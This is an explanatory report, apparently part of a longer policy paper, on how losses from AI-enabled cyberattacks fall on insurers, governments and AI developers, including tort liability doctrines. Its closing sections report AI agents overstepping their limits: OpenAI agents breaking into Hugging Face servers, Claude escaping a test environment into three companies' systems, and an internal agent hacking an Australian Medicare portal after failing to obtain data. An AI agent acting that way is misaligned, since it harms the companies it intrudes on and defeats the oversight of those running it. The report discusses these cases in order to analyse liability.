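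Insurers would therefore pay a larger share of the losses from a released hacking model than of cybercrime losses in general. In Anterola and colleagues' table, public access to a Mythos-level model adds $18 billion a year to large firms' losses from ransomware and data theft. The average loss is $4 million, well within the usual policy limits. If 60% to 70% of those firms have insurance, the extra claims come to $11 billion to $13 billion a year before retentions, while large companies will pay only about $7.4 billion in premiums in 2026. The table's figures for large firms may be much too high, but even a third of those claims would use up about half of the premiums.

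### Ten thousand losses at once

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 clients, each with a 10% chance a year of losing $100,000 in an attack, and attacks on different clients are independent. The insurer should expect 10,000 losses a year, totaling $1 billion. In nearly every year the number will be between 9,700 and 10,300, so the total stays within 3% of $1 billion. If the insurer charges each client $12,000 a year, it collects $1.2 billion and can almost certainly pay every claim.

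Now suppose that 10,000 of those clients use the same accounting program, and that each year there is a 5% chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it, costing each client a further $100,000. These losses would again total $1 billion, but they would come all at once or not at all. Their average cost is only $50 million a year. If the insurer adds $50 million to its total premiums, it collects $1.25 billion, but in the bad year it owes $2 billion.

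The insurer has to cover the missing $750 million from its own capital. If investors want 10% a year for putting that money at risk, it costs the insurer $75 million a year, on top of the expected loss of $50 million. Cover for the shared flaw then costs $125 million a year.

This problem, in which many policyholders suffer losses at once from the same cause, is called accumulation. Adding clients makes an insurer's total yearly losses more predictable relative to their size when attacks are unconnected, but new clients who use the same program as existing ones only make a bad year worse.

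Insurers don't have enough capital to cover losses above some size, whatever premium they charge. Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction* reports an estimate by Gallagher Re, Beazley and Munich Re that a single malware attack could cause insured losses as large as a full year of the world's cyber premiums. If a worm caused $150 billion in losses and insurers paid 30%, the share they paid for NotPetya, they would owe $45 billion, nearly three years of premiums. The share would probably be lower, because most of the NotPetya payout came from property policies that insurers have since rewritten.

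### Simulating attacks that haven't happened

Insurers estimate such losses with catastrophe models, which they mostly rent from three specialist firms. The insurer enters each client's size, industry, software and cloud provider. The model contains a list of possible events, such as a cloud failure or a ransomware outbreak, each with a yearly probability. It simulates thousands of years and, whenever an event occurs, calculates which clients it would hit and what each policy would pay. It then ranks the years by total loss. Out of 10,000 simulated years, the 50th worst has a loss to expect, or exceed, about once in 200 years. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for a year like that.

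A small change in the probabilities can change this figure a lot. Suppose only two events are possible, a $1 billion loss with a 2% chance each year and a $5 billion loss with a 0.4% chance. The larger one happens once in 250 years, so the once-in-200-years loss is $1 billion. If a new AI model doubles both chances, the larger event happens once in 125 years, and the once-in-200-years loss rises to $5 billion. The average yearly loss doubles, from $40 million to $80 million, but the capital requirement is five times as high.

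No claims record can show whether the chance of the larger event is 0.4% or 0.8%. Past claims are a better guide to ordinary losses, but they become outdated when attackers' ability jumps. An insurer that set its prices in January 2026 used claims from 2025 and earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. Some victims don't notice a break-in for months, and lawsuits over stolen data take longer, so claims from 2026 won't be complete until well into 2027 or later. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) from Chubb, a large insurer, acknowledges that premiums always lag behind the cost of claims.

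The models rely on experts' judgement about future attacks, which avoids some of this but is also their weakness. Two models can give different results for the same set of policies. Currat and colleagues found arguments that insurers may currently charge too much because they are unsure, and that they may charge too little because a real catastrophe has never happened.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

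Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. Between 2022 and 2024, insurers passed on half to three-quarters of their cyber premiums to reinsurers, along with a share of the risk. Under a common contract called excess of loss, the reinsurer pays only the part of the year's claims above an agreed amount. The insurer in the example above could buy $750 million of cover for claims above $1.25 billion and survive its bad year. In January 2026 an insurer bought $1 billion of such cover for cyber losses, the first purchase of that size, according to Insurance Business.

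A reinsurer can carry this risk more cheaply than the insurer because it also covers hurricanes and earthquakes, which software flaws don't cause. But its cyber contracts can all produce losses at once, because the businesses its client insurers cover use the same software. The five largest reinsurers take 62% of the premiums, so a large enough attack would bring those few companies claims from many insurers at the same time.

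Catastrophe bonds bring in outside investors, who put money into a fund and earn interest on it. If a defined event happens, the insurer gets some or all of the money. Since the money is already in the fund, the insurer doesn't have to worry whether the investors can pay later. The amounts are still small. Funds based in Bermuda, a centre for this business, issued $670 million of cyber protection in 2023, less than 2% of the $45 billion in the worm example.

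### Merck and the war exclusion

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. The best-known dispute over an exclusion began with NotPetya. Merck told its shareholders it had lost $870 million, and later claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Its policies covered loss of data but didn't mention cyberattacks. Insurers call this silent cover, and about 85% of the insured losses from NotPetya fell under such policies.

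The insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the United States and Britain had blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021. It reasoned that the insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but hadn't changed the wording, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to apply only to traditional warfare. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. The insurers still in the case settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear it.

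Merck therefore won, but only because its policies used old wording. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, had already told its members to state clearly in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. In 2022 it told those selling cyber policies to exclude, even outside a war, state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. The policy must also set out how the parties will decide who was behind an attack. Under some of the market's standard clauses, they first check whether the government of the country where the computers are located has blamed another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible.

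Currat and colleagues cite a 2025 review by insurance supervisors, which noted that courts may not have tested these clauses yet.

### Infrastructure, unpatched software and AI

Cyber policies often exclude infrastructure failures, such as those of power grids and undersea cables. A company that loses power because hackers shut down the grid usually gets nothing from its policy, but it may have a claim if hackers cause the outage by breaking into its own systems. Because of this exclusion, cyber insurance would not cover most of the losses from the $100 billion blackout in GovAI's scenario.

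Some policies pay less for an attack through old, unpatched software. The insurer might pay in full if the attack happens within 45 days of a patch's release, and only half after that. This gives clients a reason to patch. When many patches come out at once, it also shifts part of the cost onto the companies that can't keep up, which are often the ones that most need the insurance.

Most cyber policies don't yet exclude AI. Munich Re, another large reinsurer, sees no need for a broad exclusion. Swiss Re thinks existing policies may already cover some AI incidents, partly because their definitions of a computer system can include an AI model. Exclusions have gone further in other kinds of insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. This most clearly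 applies when a client's chatbot defames someone, but broad wording could also lead to disputes over whether harm from an attacker's AI is excluded.

### An attack of uncertain origin

Suppose attackers use stolen accounts on a public AI service to find a flaw in a popular file-transfer program. They encrypt the files of 4,000 companies, including the pump maker, and demand ransoms. American officials say a foreign government probably helped. That government denies it, and other countries say nothing.

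In American and English law, an insurer that relies on an exclusion generally has to prove that it applies.

| Exclusion | What the insurer would have to show | Probable result for the pump maker |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed attack | A state was behind it, and it seriously damaged a country's ability to function | Insurer pays; 4,000 idle companies are probably not enough |
| Infrastructure | The loss came from a failed grid or network, not from the client's own systems | Insurer pays |
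| Unpatched software | The client had a patch and left it too long | Insurer pays in full in the first weeks, perhaps less later |
| AI | The policy excludes AI, and the clause extends to an attacker's tools | Insurer pays under most cyber policies |

The pump maker would probably get its $20 million, though perhaps not soon. Merck waited more than six years for the last of its settlements.

If the same attack also closes hospitals and stops payments across the country, the second half of the state-backed test is easier to meet, and billions of dollars depend on whether a state was involved. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits and its code, but attackers who let a public model write the code leave fewer traces of either. The AI developer's logs might help, but the developer would have none if the attackers had used open weights on their own computers.

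### Prices in 2026

Swiss Re estimates that the price of the same cover fell about 13% in 2025 and another 5% in 2026, or 17% in total. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) describes 2026 as the fourth year of cuts in a row. The fall seems to have ended in the US, where the rating agency S&P Global finds that prices have levelled off after 13 quarters of decline and could rise in the second half of 2027 (Rosanes, 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). European prices are still under downward pressure.

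Warnings about AI grew stronger over the same months. On 31 August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that watches for financial crises. He called the effect of the most advanced AI models on cyber risk the most immediate threat to the global financial system, according to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026). In a US Federal Reserve survey, 50% of respondents named AI as a risk to financial stability, up from 30% six months before. That survey is weak evidence about hacking, since it covered only about 20 people and many of them were worried about share prices. In October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold (Sellers, 2026, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*). Later that month the G7's finance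 ministers approved exercises simulating AI cyberattacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*).

Prices can fall while risk rises because insurers want to sell more cover than customers want to buy. Claims have also been manageable, and a source interviewed by S&P Global in July called the claims landscape "relatively benign", at least in Britain. Better security at insured companies has kept the number of claims down. S&P's own analysts are more worried, and their *Soft Market, Hard Reality* describes AI and state-linked attacks as a growing pressure on claims.

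The low price of cyber insurance reflects only the losses insurers have agreed to pay, and limits and exclusions remove much of the worst case from their policies. The price is therefore not evidence that AI models are safe. Bailey could be right about the financial system even if insurers have priced their own losses correctly.

### More claims, or claims that arrive together

Insurers and modellers disagree about what AI will change. Swiss Re expects it mostly to intensify known risks, such as phishing and ransomware, rather than create new kinds of insured loss. Richard Ford of CyberCube, a firm that sells catastrophe models, emphasises claims that arrive together (Ford 2026, *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one*). Both companies have a commercial interest in their view, since a reinsurer wants customers to believe the risk is insurable and a modelling firm benefits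 if insurers worry about claims arriving together.

The available evidence is about how often claims are made. *AI Accelerates Cyber Threat Landscape, Poses New Risks for Insurers and Businesses* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that at the American insurer Travelers, claims for financial fraud and for email scams against businesses rose by 57% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. These now make up about half of Travelers' cyber claims, so if its other cyber claims stayed level, the total rose by about 22%. An insurer can manage an increase of that size by raising prices at the next renewal.

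But these claims mostly involve deceiving people, and AI that writes convincing messages has been available for years, so they are weak evidence of what a model that finds software flaws would do. Such a model could increase both the frequency and the correlation of claims, depending on how attackers use it. If each gang looks for a different flaw in each victim's own systems, insurers get more claims, but the claims are still unconnected. If many gangs find the same flaw in a common program, the claims arrive together. The second pattern is more dangerous for insurers, and a few quiet years can't rule it out.

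### The government as last payer

Victims bear any loss that is too large for insurers or falls under an exclusion, unless the government pays. In several countries, government schemes for terrorism losses already cover some cyberattacks.

| Country | Scheme | Cyber losses it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| France | GAREAT | Physical damage |
| Germany | Extremus | Physical and other damage |
| Netherlands | Dutch Terrorism Reinsurance Pool | Physical and other damage |
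| Spain | CCS | Physical damage |
| United Kingdom | Pool Re | Physical damage |
| United States | Terrorism Risk Insurance Program | Depends on whether the government certifies the attack as terrorism |

Most of these would not help a company whose files criminals have encrypted, because the attack causes no physical damage and extortion for profit isn't terrorism.

Congress created the American programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Once the Treasury certifies an attack, it pays part of the insurers' losses. Under the 2019 version of the law, each insurer first pays a deductible of 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines, and the Treasury then pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $500 million in certified losses would pay $260 million, and the Treasury would pay $240 million.

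Insurance Business' *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* explains that Treasury guidance includes cyber liability insurance in the backstop, but an attack must still meet the law's definition of terrorism. The attackers must be trying to coerce the public or influence the government, which is hard to show when nobody knows who they are. The programme also shares only losses that insurers owe, so if a cyber policy excludes state-backed attacks, neither the insurer nor the Treasury would pay for one. The 4,000 companies in the example could therefore have their claims refused because the attack was state-backed, while the Treasury decides that it wasn't terrorism.

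American officials have debated a separate cyber backstop for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeated in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025) its recommendation that two departments assess whether cyber risk calls for a federal insurance scheme. Steele gave the Treasury's view, in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Graham Steele*, that uncertainty leads insurers to write broader exclusions and investors to hold back. Andrew Garbarino, chair of the House homeland security committee, wants a cyber backstop outside the terrorism programme, according to Friedman (2025) in *House Homeland Security Chair Garbarino identifies need to create federal backstop*.

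The federal terrorism insurance programme was due to expire at the end of 2027, which gave Congress an opportunity to add a cyber provision. But the House bill largely kept the structure of the 2019 law (Casualty Actuarial Society, *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported renewal in September but called cyber unfinished business (Recamara, 2026, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*). On 8 December the House passed the final extension and sent it to the President (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

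### Would a backstop make companies careless?

The main argument against a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Suppose a security upgrade costs the pump maker $1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $60 million loss from 5% to 2%. The upgrade prevents $1.8 million in losses a year on average, so a company without insurance should buy it. If the government would pay 80% of any loss, the company would save only $360,000 a year, which is less than the upgrade costs.

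The usual reply is that this depends on which part of the loss the government pays. If it pays only losses above $50 million, the company still saves $1.5 million a year and still buys the upgrade. Currat and colleagues recommend this kind of design, in which private insurers take the first losses and only companies with good security can join the scheme. They warn that if the government alone pays, and only after the event, this creates moral hazard and gives companies less reason to invest in security. Governments step in afterward anyway, as Britain did with its loan guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover, so a country without a formal backstop may still have an informal one that nobody pays for in advance.

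That reply is partly right, but it relies on insurers to reward care, and they do so only up to a point. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2026), from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, describes a loop in which better security reduces claims and allows better cover. Many insurers insist on basic measures such as backups and a second login step. But Currat and colleagues' interviewees said that clients who go beyond the minimum get no further benefit. A company that has met the minimum therefore has little financial reason to prepare for an attack by a stronger model, with or without a backstop.

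A backstop in which taxpayers cover the largest losses also doesn't, by itself, give the companies that create much of the risk any more reason to reduce it. A software vendor can reduce the risk by searching its code for flaws, and an AI developer can do so by restricting its model. The government could give them more reason to act by charging them for the cover or requiring them to carry their own insurance.

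## Whether the model's developer can be made to pay

The pump maker recovered $1 million from its software vendor and $20 million from its insurer, leaving $39 million of its $60 million loss uncovered. It could sue the company whose AI model the criminals used, and because it never signed a contract with that company, no licence terms cap the claim. The insurer could sue too, because an insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the client's right to recover the money.

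Without a contract, the claim falls under tort law, which covers harm between people who may have no agreement with each other. In the United States, judges have made most of this law case by case, and it differs between states. Negligence is the only part that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A negligence claim has four premises:

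1. The developer owed the pump maker a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The developer breached that duty.
3. The breach caused the pump maker's loss.
4. The loss is of a kind that negligence law compensates.

Suppose the developer offered its model to the public even though its own tests had shown that a well-known jailbreak defeated the safeguards. Suppose also that the criminals used that jailbreak to make the model find the flaw and write the exploit.

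A judge usually decides whether the developer owed a duty, so the claim could fail before the developer has to hand over any documents. The pump maker has to prove that its facts are more than 50% likely to be true, which is the standard for such claims according to Lawfare, an online legal publication. Courts have little experience with suits against AI developers, and the early ones are mostly about suicide and violence rather than hacking.

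### The criminal between the developer and the victim

The developer's best argument that it owed victims no duty of care is that someone else did the hacking. Courts often refuse to make a business pay for its customers' crimes. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check that a buyer has a driving licence. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because the makers were several sales removed from the criminals and the number of possible plaintiffs was very large.

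Both points apply to AI models. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties somebody's crypto wallet. He finds it implausible that the developer should pay just because its model made the theft possible. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, also sees a need to limit who can sue over software.

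The pump maker can answer that American law recognises a general duty not to create risks of physical harm, including by making a crime possible. A photo editor died in the anthrax attacks of 2001, and his widow sued the US government, alleging that the anthrax came from an army laboratory. In 2008 Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone who keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Someone else's crime also doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that crime. A developer that has published test results on its model's hacking ability can hardly say that it couldn't foresee hacking.

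A hacking model has many more lawful uses than anthrax, so a judge could reasonably follow the gun and car cases. But the developer of a hosted model has much more control than a gun maker, because it can watch what each customer does and close the account. The case for a duty is therefore strongest when the developer had a warning about a particular user.

A current suit may test this. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a woman is suing OpenAI for negligence and design defect, among other things. She says she reported a ChatGPT user who was stalking her, and that OpenAI called the report serious but didn't restrict his account. A ruling in her favour would help a hacked company most if the developer had ignored a similar warning.

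Scholars disagree about how far the duty should extend. Abungu (2026) calls duty the most urgent point for reform and wants courts to replace case-by-case inquiries with clear rules that favour plaintiffs. This proposal covers only personal injuries caused by autonomous agents. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued in 2024 that only specific applications of AI should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to free developers from all liability for misuse, but does not settle the limits of the duty.

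### Whether the developer was careless

The pump maker has unusually good evidence of a breach, because the developer knew about the jailbreak. In other cases, a developer could argue that it took every available precaution, since nobody can predict everything a model will do. The law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that negligence law can't deal with such cases, and argues for stricter liability for that reason.

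Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing the model can itself be careless. In 2014 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Similarly, a developer that can't make a dangerous model safe can choose not to release it. This argument seems right, although a court would also have to weigh the model's benefits to defenders.

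The pump maker's example also implies that a developer that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to test less, because its own tests are the best evidence against it. Ramakrishnan thinks this is a serious problem for any system that relies on lawsuits alone, since society depends on developers to discover most of the risks.

### Which model the criminals used

If the criminals used a hosted model, the developer's logs may contain the requests that produced the exploit, but the developer has no such logs for a model with open weights.

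Suppose investigators know that one of three open-weight models wrote the exploit but can't tell which, so each has about a one-in-three chance of having written it. The pump maker then loses its case against all three developers, because it can't show that any one of them is more than 50% likely to be responsible.

Courts have occasionally made an exception. Many daughters of women who took the drug DES during pregnancy later developed cancer and couldn't identify which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them recover damages from each maker in proportion to its share of the market. Under the same rule, if the three AI models had 50%, 30% and 20% of the downloads, their developers would owe the pump maker $30 million, $18 million and $12 million.

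Dividing liability by market share is unlikely to work for AI models. DES was the same drug and equally dangerous whoever made it, but the three models would differ in ability, and perhaps only one developer was careless. In *Hamilton*, the New York court refused to apply this method to gun makers, partly because guns differ and their makers sell them in different ways.

### Whether another model would have served

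Even with complete logs, the pump maker has to show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The developer can reply that the criminals would have used a rival's model. Economists make the same comparison when they calculate marginal damage, but here it could decide whether one victim gets any compensation. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Forrest (2026) pointed out in *A Model Too Powerful to Release* that other models might already have the same abilities.

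This defence gets stronger as rivals catch up. A developer whose model is seven months ahead can't easily claim that the criminals could have used another one. Once several equal models are available without safeguards, the claim is probably true. In between, a court would have to guess how long the criminals would have needed with a weaker model.

A developer might argue that the attack would soon have happened anyway with another company's model. The usual answer is that a defendant who brings a harm forward has still caused it. A man who shoots his neighbour can't defend himself by proving that somebody else planned to poison the neighbour the next day. It is less clear that courts would say the same about a company that supplied one of several equivalent tools. They might also limit the damages to the extra loss from the attack happening sooner. If they accepted the defence in full, every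 developer could point to the others and none would have to pay.

The pump maker also has to connect its loss to the particular thing the developer did wrong. That is hard to prove, because if the developer had fixed the known jailbreak, the criminals might have found a different one a week later, and nobody can rerun events to find out.

Judges have sometimes relaxed this requirement when the carelessness was clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman took twice the maximum dose of a drug, as prescribed, and developed a fatal lung disease. She couldn't prove that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, had caused it. A federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it raises the risk of a certain harm, and that harm then happens, a court may infer that the act caused it. In another case, a ship's captain didn't try to rescue a sailor who was last seen more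 than five hours earlier. The ship's owner had to pay full damages even though nobody knew whether a search would have saved the sailor.

Ramakrishnan expects victims of AI misuse to benefit from similar flexibility. The pump maker plausibly would, since its attackers used a known jailbreak, which is the risk the developer ignored. But these rulings help only once the victim has identified the model, so they do little for victims of attacks that used open-weight models.

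### Losses that negligence law may not compensate

Even if the pump maker proved everything so far, it could still recover nothing, because negligence law mainly protects people against injury and property damage. It usually doesn't compensate pure economic loss, which is also why the builders waiting for pumps couldn't expect to recover from the software vendor.

The classic American case is *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock company carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the firm renting the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The US Supreme Court held that the dry dock company owed the renter nothing, because the propeller belonged to the shipowner. Four years later, in *Ultramares v. Touche*, New York's highest court ruled that accountants who had carelessly approved false accounts were not liable in negligence to a lender that relied on them.

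California still applies the rule strictly, which matters because several large AI developers are based there. A gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, and local shops lost their customers for months. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the shops could not recover purely economic losses from the gas company.

The rule still allows a company to claim lost profit that follows from damage to its own property. If careless workers burn down a factory, for example, the owner can claim the profit lost during rebuilding. So the pump maker's claim depends on whether encrypted files count as damaged property.

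| Loss | Amount | If encrypted files are damaged property | If they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump maker's repairs | $15 million | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Pump maker's lost profit | $45 million | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Suppliers' cancelled orders | $15 million | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Builders' delays | $25 million | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Total the developer could owe | $100 million | $60 million | $0 |

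The table assumes that the attack ruined no hardware, because ruined hardware would clearly be property damage. Courts have disagreed about whether ransomware does physical damage. In 2020 a federal court in Maryland found that it had physically damaged an embroidery company's computer system. In 2022 Ohio's Supreme Court found that it had not physically damaged a billing company's software, because software has no physical existence. Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither decision settles whether such an attack counts as property damage in a negligence case.

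Even the better result for the pump maker leaves out $40 million of the $100 million. For an attack like NotPetya, the share left out could be much higher, because most of the estimated loss fell on the hacked firms' customers. The rule might also complicate a claim by a bank customer whose money a hacker stole, as Ramakrishnan notes.

Some courts make exceptions. In 1985, New Jersey's highest court allowed an airline to sue a railway after a chemical accident closed the airline's terminal, because the railway could have foreseen that this particular neighbour would lose money. Few states have gone as far, and an AI developer has no reason to foresee losses at one particular pump maker among millions of companies. Courts also make exceptions for special relationships, such as that between a professional and a client, but a hacked company has no such relationship with a developer it has never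 dealt with.

The usual reason for the rule is that the number of possible claims would otherwise be almost unlimited, and that reason is unusually strong for a model that millions of people can use. The rule also has a large effect here because most losses from hacking are economic.

### Product liability and strict liability

Product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, sometimes without proof of carelessness. The law is not yet clear on whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida decided that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In lawsuits over harm to young users, a federal judge treated some social media features as products, while a California state judge decided that the platforms were not products.

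Even if models are products, this law covers only those that somebody sells or distributes commercially. It would not apply if a thief stole the weights or if the developer used the model only internally. It probably wouldn't apply to a developer that published weights with no commercial motive, as Ramakrishnan points out. The pump maker would also have to show a defect, and a model that follows a hacker's instructions has arguably worked as designed. It would have a better case if a safeguard failed against a well-known jailbreak.

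Weil goes further, arguing in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the most advanced AI should be treated much like blasting rock or keeping tigers. People who do those things must pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were, because the activities stay dangerous even when done with care. Under such a rule, the victim would no longer have to prove carelessness, which is expensive to investigate.

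Courts would have to depart from their usual practice to hold developers strictly liable for misuse of their models. They have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, such as explosives, and not to those who sell them. The American Law Institute's most recent summary of American tort law also excludes activities in common use, and releasing a model that can hack will look less unusual as more companies build them.

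Another objection is that strict liability could discourage releases that would reduce losses overall. Suppose a release lets criminals cause $2 billion of losses and helps defenders prevent $5 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would owe the full $2 billion but earn only what defenders pay for the model. If they pay $1 billion, the developer will withhold the model, even though releasing it would have reduced losses by $3 billion. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, says the government should subsidize such benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help, because the developer would still gain by blocking every risky request, including useful ones from defenders.

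He also points out that even under strict liability the victim must prove which model the attacker used, a problem that applies particularly to hacking. A developer could therefore reduce what it expects to pay by publishing the weights, since it would have no logs of what people do with them. Negligence law at least discourages this, because a court could find it careless to publish a dangerous model without good reason.

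Weil's most original proposal concerns losses too large for anyone to pay. Suppose a developer with assets of $10 billion releases a model with a 0.1% chance of causing a $150 billion worm. If that happened, victims would be left with at least $140 billion, so the developer can ignore $140 million of expected loss (0.1% × $140 billion). Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, would use punitive damages, an extra payment on top of compensation, to bring that expected cost forward into smaller cases. If the model also has a 10% chance of causing an ordinary loss like the pump maker's, the extra payment in such a case would be:

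$140 million ÷ 10% = $1.4 billion

This makes economic sense, because the developer would then take the whole risk into account when deciding whether to release the model. But $1.4 billion is about 23 times the pump maker's $60 million. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and that courts can't use them to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. The idea would therefore be hard to apply without a change in the law.

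Neither product liability nor strict liability would help the builders much. Both generally cover physical harm to people and property, so even if the builders didn't have to prove fault, the purely economic nature of their loss would still be an obstacle.

### Aiding and abetting the hacker

A person who knowingly helps someone commit a wrong can owe the victim the same damages as the wrongdoer. This rule would help a hacked company, because the limits on recovering pure economic loss apply mainly to carelessness, not to intentional wrongs. But the company would have to prove that the developer knowingly helped the hacker, which would be difficult.

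In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because Islamic State had used their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and the companies had only offered Islamic State the same services as everyone else and failed to remove it. The Court was interpreting an anti-terrorism law, but it relied on general principles of tort law that state judges are likely to consult.

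In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government argued that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court unanimously held that this was not enough either, because being indifferent to a customer's crimes is different from wanting them to succeed, and Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the makers had assisted. Mexico needed this argument because a federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. No law specifically gives AI developers that protection, so *Smith & Wesson* would not stop the pump maker from claiming negligence.

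Under these rulings, publishing open weights would almost never count as aiding a hacker, even if the developer was certain that some users would be criminals. The same is true of offering a hosted model whose safeguards sometimes fail. A developer would be much more likely to be held liable if it identified an account as a ransomware gang's and kept serving it for the fees. This gives developers an incentive not to investigate their customers closely, although a court can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge.

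### Hosted models, open weights and the developer's own agents

The obstacles disappear one by one as the developer gets closer to the attack.

| | Stranger misuses a hosted model | Stranger misuses open weights | Developer's own agent breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal in between | Yes, but the developer can block the account | Yes, and the developer has no control | No |
| Evidence of which model it was | Developer's logs | Often none | Developer's logs |
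| Defence that another model would have served | Good once equal models are available | Good once equal open models are available | Very weak |
| Pure economic loss | Obstacle | Obstacle | Obstacle in negligence |
| Victim's chance of recovering | Low to moderate | Very low | Best of the three |

The developer that keeps the most control over its model is therefore the easiest to sue, while victims have almost no claim against one that publishes the weights. This result is perverse, because respondents to GovAI's survey thought publishing the weights was riskier than offering a safeguarded service. The fault standard only partly corrects this problem.

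The third column covers cases where an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, breaks into somebody's system while working for its developer. This happened several times in 2026. In July, two OpenAI agents got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that Claude had entered three companies' systems (Zimmermann, 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). Anthropic later reported a fourth case. It said a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, and the models had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real.

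A developer can't blame a criminal for these break-ins. A 2025 California law also bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't create a new right to damages, and defendants can still dispute causation. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal answer for such cases. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026).

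Laws against hacking offer a way around the rule that limits negligence claims for purely economic loss. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the cost of responding to a break-in and for revenue lost when it interrupts their service. But the defendant must have acted knowingly or intentionally, and the act rules out claims for negligently designed software. A company whose AI agent unexpectedly broke into a system can argue that it didn't intend the break-in, so it matters what the company knew beforehand.

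In the first suit over such an incident, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). It also alleges that OpenAI switched off the agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

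LASST is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop such conduct, not to compensate anyone. A victory could therefore change how OpenAI tests its models, but it wouldn't make OpenAI repay Hugging Face's costs. OpenAI's agents didn't hack LASST, but the group argues that it can sue under California's law against unfair business practices because it had to divert staff time to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar basis for a medical association's suit in 2023, so LASST may well have the right to sue.

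Hugging Face could claim those costs itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he didn't intend to sue, though he thinks companies should be held accountable for such incidents, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI та Anthropic можуть опинитися під судом через атаки ШІ* (2026). A company that depends on a large AI developer's products or customers may have good reasons not to sue it.

### The Australian Medicare portal

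The best-documented break-in by a developer's own agent happened in Australia. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a health institute and failed. It then hacked a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and took both public and non-public data.

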